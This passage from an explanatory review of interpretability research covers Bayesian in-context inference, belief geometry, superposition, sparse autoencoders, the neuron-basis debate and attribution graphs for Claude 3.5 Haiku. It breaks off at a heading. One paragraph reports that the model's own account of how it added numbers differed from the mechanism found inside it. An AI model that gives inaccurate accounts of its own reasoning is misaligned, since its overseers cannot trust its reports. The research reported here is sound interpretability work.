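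The researchers also compared architectures, including an LSTM and Mamba. An LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size summary. Mamba does this too, but its update rule depends more flexibly on the input. In the third task, associative recall, the network sees 16 pairs of symbols and must then give the partner of one of the symbols.

| Architecture | Bijections, error in bits | Hidden Markov models, error in bits | Associative recall, accuracy |
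|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | about chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference has three ingredients: accumulating evidence, carrying a belief forward as the hidden state changes, and retrieving stored items by content. They credit transformers with all three, Mamba with the first two and LSTMs with only the first. But the transformer in their comparison had an error of 0.049 bits on hidden Markov models, about 650 times that of a transformer of nearly the same size that they had tuned for the task. If tuning can make so much difference, the comparison shows what each architecture achieved in these runs, not what it can do, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Another weakness is that retrieval involves no uncertainty, since the right answer is always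 in the context.

On a fourth task, linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the transformer's divergence from the ideal was 0.034 nats, about 40 times as large as on bijections.

From ablations, probes and the geometry of activations, Agarwal and colleagues infer a mechanism with three stages:

1. The first layer sets up a separate direction for each possible symbol. Its attention keys, the vectors that other positions match against, were closer to perpendicular than random vectors would be, and deleting one particular head did far more damage than deleting any other.
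2. The middle layers rule out candidates. Attention focuses more and more on the symbols that are still possible, and deleting any one layer raised the error more than tenfold.
3. The last layers refine the probabilities. Late in training, attention outputs spread out along a curve ordered by entropy.

The ablations show that the layers matter, but not that each performs the function attributed to it. The curve is also ambiguous. In the bijection task, the entropy for a new input depends only on its position in the sequence, so a curve ordered by entropy is also ordered by position, which any transformer has to represent.

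### Matching a posterior without Bayes' rule

A literal Bayesian calculation for the bijection task would keep a probability for each of the $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ bijections and set it to zero whenever an example ruled that bijection out. A far simpler program makes identical predictions by crossing off the outputs that have already appeared and dividing the probability equally among the rest. Agarwal and colleagues designed their tasks to separate genuine inference from task-specific heuristics, but this simpler program is itself a task-specific heuristic. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that their result concerns the input-output function.

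Testing a network outside its training family can give stronger evidence, because the theorem no longer guarantees that it will agree with the ideal. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on sequences built from 64 symbols, each encoding a pair of values that changed independently. After training, they scrambled the code. A Bayesian predictor that still relies on the old code treats the two values as independent, so it keeps making avoidable errors however long the sequence is. They calculated that these errors should carry a penalty of 2.24 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the penalty was 2.30 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.31 for the transformer.

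In another test, they changed the rules for one or both parts in the middle of a sequence. In theory, changing both should add twice as much loss as changing one, or 0.345 bits per token at the end of the sequence, and they measured 0.350. Any predictor that treats the two parts separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the result is better evidence that the network separates the parts than that it follows Bayes' rule. The test with scrambled code is stronger evidence for Bayes' rule, because the network made the same mistakes as a Bayesian with the wrong assumptions. Even so, Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

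Mathematical arguments that attention is inherently Bayesian do not settle whether transformers perform Bayesian inference on their context either. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) proves that any transformer with sigmoid activations carries out belief propagation, an algorithm in which the nodes of a graph exchange and combine probabilities. The proof covers random weights as well as trained ones, so it cannot explain what a network gains from training.

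In *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, Chedid (2026) gives assumptions under which the output of attention is a posterior mean, and shows that this would not guarantee good predictions. A quantity that is equally likely to be −1 or 1 has the same mean as a quantity that is certainly 0, but the two may require different predictions. To find out whether a trained network uses Bayes' rule, researchers have to look for the beliefs inside it.

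### Beliefs as points in space

A belief about three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the ideal belief to another point. For some hidden Markov models, the points that can occur form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on a process of this kind. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the ideal belief for each input, and the fractal appeared, even on inputs they had left out of the fit. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure could not have produced the pattern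 by itself.

In that process, different beliefs also lead to different predictions for the next token, so the network might have represented only the predictions. In a second process, different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an ideal observer must remember it to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations tracked distances between the ideal beliefs closely ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2$ = 0.31). The beliefs were spread over several layers, and the researchers found them only by combining the activations of all the layers.

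If five independent processes each have three states, a belief about one process varies in two dimensions. A joint belief about every combination of their states needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found that transformers used about 10, with each belief in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. The networks had an implicit bias towards treating the world as made of parts. Those with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still began with separate beliefs, which made them somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions only later.

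All of this evidence comes from probes, so it does not show that the networks use these beliefs.

### A belief that stores only a direction

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, went further and changed the belief. They trained 45 transformers, with about 4,000 weights each, on groups of three tokens in random order. One token stands for a cause that is either plus or minus, and the other two stand for its effects. In one version, each effect has the same sign as the cause 80% of the time, so one positive effect makes the odds of a positive cause 4 to 1, and two make them 16 to 1. Independent pieces of evidence add up in the natural logarithm of the odds, which the second positive effect doubles from about 1.39 to 2.77.

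After attention, the networks had an internal direction that represented the evidence, but it took only three values: positive, negative and zero. Two plus tokens gave the same value as one because attention takes an average, and the average of two equal signs is the same sign. Opposite signs cancel.

The strength of the evidence came from the final normalisation, a standard step that rescales the activations to a fixed size just before the output. Each of the three tokens also has a component that identifies its role, and these three components add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. This makes the activations smaller after two tokens than after one, so the normalisation step enlarges everything more, including the evidence. The network therefore adjusts for the number of tokens without a separate counter.

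The researchers then pushed the activations along the evidence direction and recorded two predictions, one for the cause and one for the other effect. Bayes' rule links the two. If a positive cause is 80% likely, a positive effect should be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% likely. The predictions moved together roughly as the rule requires. This result is much better evidence for Bayesian inference than a successful probe, because the network uses the same internal quantity for both predictions in the right proportion.

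The mechanism was less accurate on combinations that the researchers had held back from training. On these, one effect had the right weight, but two together had less than twice that weight, because the activations shrank only about two-thirds as much as on combinations used in training. So the networks had a general method, but its accuracy depended on how well several components were aligned.

### What extra layers add

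Work on such small networks does not explain why large transformers need so many layers. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) treats each layer as a round of measurements on the unknown task. Attention computes a few numbers by pooling across all the examples, and the MLPs can use the results to determine what the next layer measures. In a network with one layer, all the measurements have to be fixed in advance.

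In linear regression with a Gaussian prior, choosing each measurement after seeing the earlier results gives no advantage, because a measurement reduces the uncertainty by the same amount whatever its result. Trained networks with one layer and with many layers did equally well when the total number of measurements was the same.

Depth does help when the possible tasks form a hierarchy. Raj and Reddy represented each task as a path through a tree that forks in two at every level. If the first measurement shows that the path goes left, the second layer can ignore the right half of the tree. Following three forks in this adaptive way takes three measurements, whereas measuring every fork that might matter takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Some fixed plans need fewer than seven because they combine all the forks at one level into a single measurement, but they are more sensitive to noise. In their setting,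 noise limits such a plan to about 2.8 levels and the adaptive method to about 5.6.

Trained multi-layer networks beat the best fixed plan the researchers could compute but did worse than the adaptive method. To test the mechanism, Raj and Reddy recorded which measurements a network chose for one task and patched those choices into a run on another. The patch caused large errors when the two paths split near the top of the tree and it began in an early layer, but it made little difference when the paths shared most of their forks. The networks had therefore been using earlier results to choose later measurements.

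Most of these experiments used simplified attention that omits part of the standard calculation, though depth also helped in more conventional networks. Each layer narrows down the possibilities left for the next, so the algorithm differs from both a step of gradient descent and a list of all possible tasks with their probabilities.

### Evidence from large language models

For ordinary text, nobody knows the family of tasks or the prior, so we can't compare a language model with an exact posterior. The theorem still applies in principle to any distribution of documents, but there it implies only that the best predictor gives every token its true conditional probability, which doesn't help us find a mechanism.

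Researchers can test some consequences of Bayesian updating without knowing the prior. One is that the forecast should stay the same on average after the next observation, because a Bayesian who expected it to rise would already have raised it. With the coins above, the chance of a head after one head is 68%. It rises to about 76.5% if the next toss is a head and falls to 50% if it is a tail, and the weighted average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68. In 2024 Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this property, which they took as evidence against the Bayesian account. In 2025 Gupta and colleagues reported that models given coin tosses broadly followed Bayesian updating, and that their errors came mainly from poor priors. The results are compatible, because a system can approximate Bayesian updating on simple data without doing so in general.

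Evidence about internal beliefs is also beginning to appear. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight states influenced its choice of words. The states formed a ring, and the variable could move only to a neighbouring state. A new model with 110 million weights then learned from the text alone. A linear probe of this model recovered an ideal observer's belief about the hidden variable with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

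The same kind of probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on a control model trained on text in which the variable could jump to any state. Most of the probe's success on the main model therefore came from information about the current state in recent words, and only a small part from what the model had learned about how the states follow one another. The main model's internal representations of the states did form a ring, though this was not their most prominent pattern. The true order of the states fitted best out of 2,520 possible orders, which was not the case for either of two control models.

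In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on real text, for groups of features whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape, as a belief about a few hidden states would. The search singled out 13 groups. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did, in at least one of two tests. None of three randomly assembled groups passed either test. Pushing the model's activations towards a corner of the shape gave less conclusive results, because the random groups often did about as well as the real ones. Only one of the five groups also had a clear effect on the text, and it seemed to distinguish first-person from third-person writing. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

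The best support for a shared mechanism comes from function vectors, which are compact internal summaries of a task. If researchers take a function vector from a run with one set of examples and patch it into a run with another set, the model performs the task from the first run. In Raj and Reddy's theory, such a summary is the running result that guides later layers. Other researchers have found function vectors in the middle layers of several families of models with billions of weights. These experiments show that large models infer a task from the prompt and act on a stored representation of it, but not that the representation contains probabilities for the alternative tasks, which Bayesian inference would require.

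## What are the parts in which a large network computes?

Researchers looking for a belief or a function vector already know what they expect to find. But to explain a computation nobody has a theory of, they first have to divide the network into parts. Neurons are the obvious candidates, and early interpretability research followed the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that single nerve cells are the basic units of the nervous system.

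Many artificial neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known example in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that an OpenAI project in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its loosest measure. The same year, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are polysemantic too.

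### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons but three features, A, B and C, would be useful. The network can point them 120° apart:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The neurons' activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero.

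| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is present. With two, they are half as strong as they should be, and with all three, they cancel to zero. If each feature is present independently on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on only 0.03% of inputs, so the network can represent a third feature with very little error. If each is present half the time, two or more coincide on half of all inputs, and the arrangement is close to useless. Small networks trained on artificial data do learn arrangements like this triangle when the features are rare.

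Neither neuron has a clear meaning here. The first is positive for A and negative for B or C. Larger layers have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions, because two random directions among 4,096 neurons typically have a cosine of about 1/64, where 0 means perpendicular.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, a distinction drawn in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. For example, two neurons could store two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the neurons' axes. Both neurons would then respond to both features, but the feature directions would not overlap, and a rotation would align each feature with its own neuron.

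### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Training it takes four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations $x$ at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer.
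2. Feed $x$ into an encoder, which produces a much longer list of numbers, $h$. Each number is the strength of one candidate feature.
3. Feed $h$ into a decoder, which multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$.
4. Adjust the autoencoder's weights by gradient descent to reduce its loss, and repeat. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

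In the basic version,

$$h = \max(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}h + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i.$$

The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. Their length is fixed because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest strengths. After training, researchers (or another language model) label each feature by reading the passages on which it is strongest.

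Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they amplified the feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge. A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input and so approximates a step of the computation. Researchers use transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace how one feature influences the next.

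The sparsity penalty can also make the autoencoder learn features that the model does not have. Suppose the model has one direction for "red" and another for "circle", and the two usually occur together. The autoencoder can reconstruct a red circle by adding these two directions, but it can also learn a single "red circle" direction halfway between them, which gives the same reconstruction with a lower total strength. This lowers the loss, so the learned dictionary depends on the penalty as well as on how the model represents red circles.

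### What the reconstruction costs

Researchers measure how much an autoencoder misses by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and letting the forward pass continue. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reports that when Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that the best autoencoders of the time typically raised a model's loss to that of one trained with 1% to 10% of the compute. That estimate is for one autoencoder at one layer, whereas tracing a circuit requires several.

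Many papers measured the damage on a scale that made it look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2, deleting the activations raises it to 12, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.5. The autoencoder then "recovers" 95% of the loss, but an increase from 2 to 2.5 can undo most of a large model's training. Leo Gao agreed with Bushnaq that such percentages are misleadingly high. Neel Nanda broadly agreed, but cautioned that loss is hard to convert accurately into compute.

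Sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries explain more of a network's activations, but only up to a point. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits a curve to the error of autoencoders of increasing size, and the curve levels off with about 19% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

The features also depend on the transcoder's random starting weights. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in those weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 of them had a close match in the other. For most dictionary sizes, more than half of the matching features also lined up with a single neuron in the original model, although transcoders were meant to find better units than neurons.

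### The case for neurons

In most current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through an activation function and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies this activation by a fixed vector and adds the product to the residual stream. Researchers often treat the two signs, or poles, as separate units because different inputs produce them.

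In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a study from the research organisation Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further, arguing that the field had misread its original evidence for superposition.

Part of that evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in the image classifier InceptionV1. A car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is spread across unrelated neurons and later recovered.

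The other part was the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neuron was easy to interpret. Cammarata blames architectural faults that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools for inspecting them. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easily interpretable. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated features together, these networks should have mixed such features the most. This is good evidence against superposition in this family of image models, but language models have to handle a far larger number of rare facts and phrases, for which superposition would be most useful.

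In Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning branches during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

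These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the count depends on how weak an activation one includes. Branching makes the problem worse, because almost any two topics can be linked through enough intermediate steps. Observing a neuron throughout training can check whether it developed through the proposed steps, but the finished model alone doesn't show how its neurons developed.

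### The companion study

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents Goodfire's more technical case. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

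Next they asked how many roles each neuron has. They traced each neuron's strong activations back to the earlier neurons that caused them and forward to the later neurons that used them, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This definition counts roles by how the network treats inputs, so two inputs that look unrelated to a reader can belong to one mode.

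Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues judged these descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation token by token. In the range of strong activations, putting these guesses in place of the deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
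- From the description, a model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass. The description "mentions Colorado" would separate the right passages from random ones even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's rivers. The second test is harder because it requires the right values in the right places. The third shows that the descriptions work beyond the examples used to write them.

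A capable agent might be able to describe almost any pattern of activity, so the paper also includes random directions as baselines. Neurons are special units only if descriptions fit them better than they fit arbitrary mixtures of neurons. We would expect a better fit for neurons because the activation function works on each one separately, so rotating their activations would change what the layer computes. The residual stream has no such preferred axes.

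### How many neurons does one prediction need?

The 92.2% figure leaves out the model's shared expert, which runs on every token alongside the experts that the router picks. Tigges and colleagues left this shared expert unchanged. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted it too and found that the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, instead of 7.8%. When they ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

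They then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Each of those neurons could still have a clear meaning, but an explanation of one token that had to mention 286,000 of them would explain little, so someone would have to find a way to group them.

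inneratom-ai also found that the router accounts for some of the apparent cleanness. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective when the researchers measured them only on the tokens the router had sent. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. They have not run this check on the model Goodfire used.

### Meaning by input and meaning by output

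A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the probability of "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so its output is the same even though it is polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this example to argue that earlier researchers focused too much on what makes neurons fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

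*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* describes a practical test of neurons, chosen by their inputs and outputs, as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons more directly with features learned by transcoders, with mixed results. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly harder over the full range. However, keeping only the model's most active neurons and adding a small trained correction preserved the model's text predictions better than transcoders did, even though transcoders reconstructed the activations more accurately. So some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce has little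 effect on the model's behaviour.

Transcoders were much better than neurons at capturing very specific features, such as particular two-word phrases. They had a feature that responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of 1,500 cases, whereas neurons almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons rather than one dedicated to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons gave a cleaner signal. This is what superposition predicts on a small scale, although Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents these features.

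Training a model to have clean neurons is another way to test whether ordinary ones are already clean. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer in which only a few neurons per layer can be active at once. A language model described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to tell ten passages that activated the neuron from ten that did not. The language model was right 86.6% of the time, 43% better than for an ordinary transformer with the same loss, which implies about 61% for the ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. Neurons in small ordinary models can therefore be hard to describe, at least with this method.

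### What neurons compute together

Even perfect labels would leave much of the mechanism unexplained. In 2024, Transluce used a program to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The automatic description of the "John" neuron did not even mention John. The catalogue also did not explain the model's more complex behaviour, because a list of what makes each neuron fire does not include the steps the neurons carry out together. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, judges Goodfire's work by the field's original aim, which was to reverse engineer a model's computations in order to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. Descriptions that predict a neuron's activity on ordinary text achieve less than that.

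Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tried to find the groups of neurons. They estimated which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B most influenced the next token on each of ten million prompts. They then linked neurons that were influential together more often than expected by chance, and split the resulting network into "communities". To pass a test on new prompts, a community had to meet two conditions: deleting it changed the prediction substantially, and keeping it while deleting nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers left the prediction almost unchanged.

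One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Deleting all six gave a median divergence of 4.99 from the original prediction. Keeping only those six and four neurons that are almost always active, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. Deleting any one of the six made almost no difference because the others compensated, even though the strongest produced most of the effect when it was the only one left. Ablating single neurons would have missed this mechanism. In a different community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron caused a large change.

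Communities of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. When Shilov and colleagues required one community to account for at least twelve layers, the figure fell to 3.3%. A language model sorted the communities by function and put 42.3% of them under common phrases and only 3.7% under retrieval and computation. The low coverage means that for most predictions, researchers cannot yet name a small group of neurons responsible. Small mechanisms may still exist for the prompts that weren't covered, because the method examines only the last token's position and misses any process that gathers information at several positions.

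### Features that are not single directions

A sparse autoencoder models activations as sums of features, each with a single direction and a strength given by a single number. Some of the best-understood representations do not fit this description. The small networks that learned modular addition place each number on a circle, which takes two dimensions. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found similar circles in language models for the days of the week and the months of the year.

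When the months are arranged in a circle, January and February are 30° apart, so the cosine between their directions is 0.87. An autoencoder can give each month its own entry, but these entries overlap heavily, and a list of twelve separate features doesn't show that December is next to January. The circle is the relevant part when the model has to work out which month comes three months after November.

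Models represent a character's position within a line of text in a similar way. In 2025 Gurnee and colleagues found a family of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that each peak at a different position and together let the model predict where the line will break. Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight such features in Gemma 3 4B, and seven of them followed a single neuron closely. So autoencoder features and neurons can match closely, but a description of any one of them leaves out the scale of positions to which it belongs.

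Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B shows how the different kinds of part can fit together. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer, which the model also uses for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Each neuron follows a wave with a particular period, as in the small networks, and together they write to a space of only a few dimensions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski deleted the contributions of the transcoder features that matched these neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. As in modular addition, the sum emerges only from several waves together, although each neuron has a short, accurate description and might well pass as having one job. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats neurons, features, circuits and the geometry of whole populations as compatible descriptions at different scales. Researchers need several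 of these descriptions to explain addition, because they need the neurons to locate the mechanism, the waves to describe what each neuron contributes, and the shared space to explain how the contributions become a number.

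## Which steps of reasoning have been traced inside large language models?

Attribution graphs show how the parts of a network combine to produce one next token on one prompt. Researchers build them from transcoder features. Anthropic researchers published the method in March 2025, together with case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. In July 2026 they added the Jacobian lens, a tool that requires less compute and turns a layer's activations into a ranked list of words.

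### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph in five steps:

1. Train a more readable replacement for the MLPs. They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
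2. Fit the replacement to one prompt. Copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run, hold them fixed, and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Draw the graph. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The edges are the direct effects of one node on another.
4. Prune it by removing the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
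5. Group similar features by hand, and test the resulting hypothesis by intervening on the original model.

Holding attention and normalisation fixed makes the effect of one feature on another linear. If $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the paths from $s$ to $t$, then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t},$$

where $A_{s\to t}$ is the edge and $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. The edge is then 2. If the Texas feature also receives 1 from a "state" feature and −0.5 from an error node, its total input is 2.5, and the graph accounts for every part of it.

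Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the published diagrams are heavily simplified.

The fitted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on its prompt, but only because the error nodes correct what it gets wrong. Without them, the best transcoder for an 18-layer test model agreed with that model's top prediction on 50% of a set of moderately difficult tokens. Even a perfect match in output would not guarantee the same mechanism, so the last step is necessary. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. Changes to the replacement and to the original had similar effects one layer later,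 but the differences grew over further layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first, or memorised a similar sentence.

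In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. Both groups promote "Austin". When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

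The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. But the graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The interventions do not show how much each route contributes, because the researchers inhibited features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values, which is a stronger change than deleting them.

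### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In another case, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since a language model produces one token at a time, it might have selected the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

The graph suggested that the model chose the second line's last word before writing the line, because features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The planned word also affected the words before it, including "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. In the original couplet, the same kind of intervention had no effect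 at any other position.

They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for the other words, or the model may not always choose its rhyme in advance.

### Two paths to one sum

For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other computes the last digit exactly, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95.

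When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two paths in the graph for this longer conversation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about its algorithm.

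The last-digit feature also appears outside arithmetic. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume dates from 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for last digits 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence for a reusable operation than the original sum, because the citation contains no explicit addition problem.

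### What the graphs leave out

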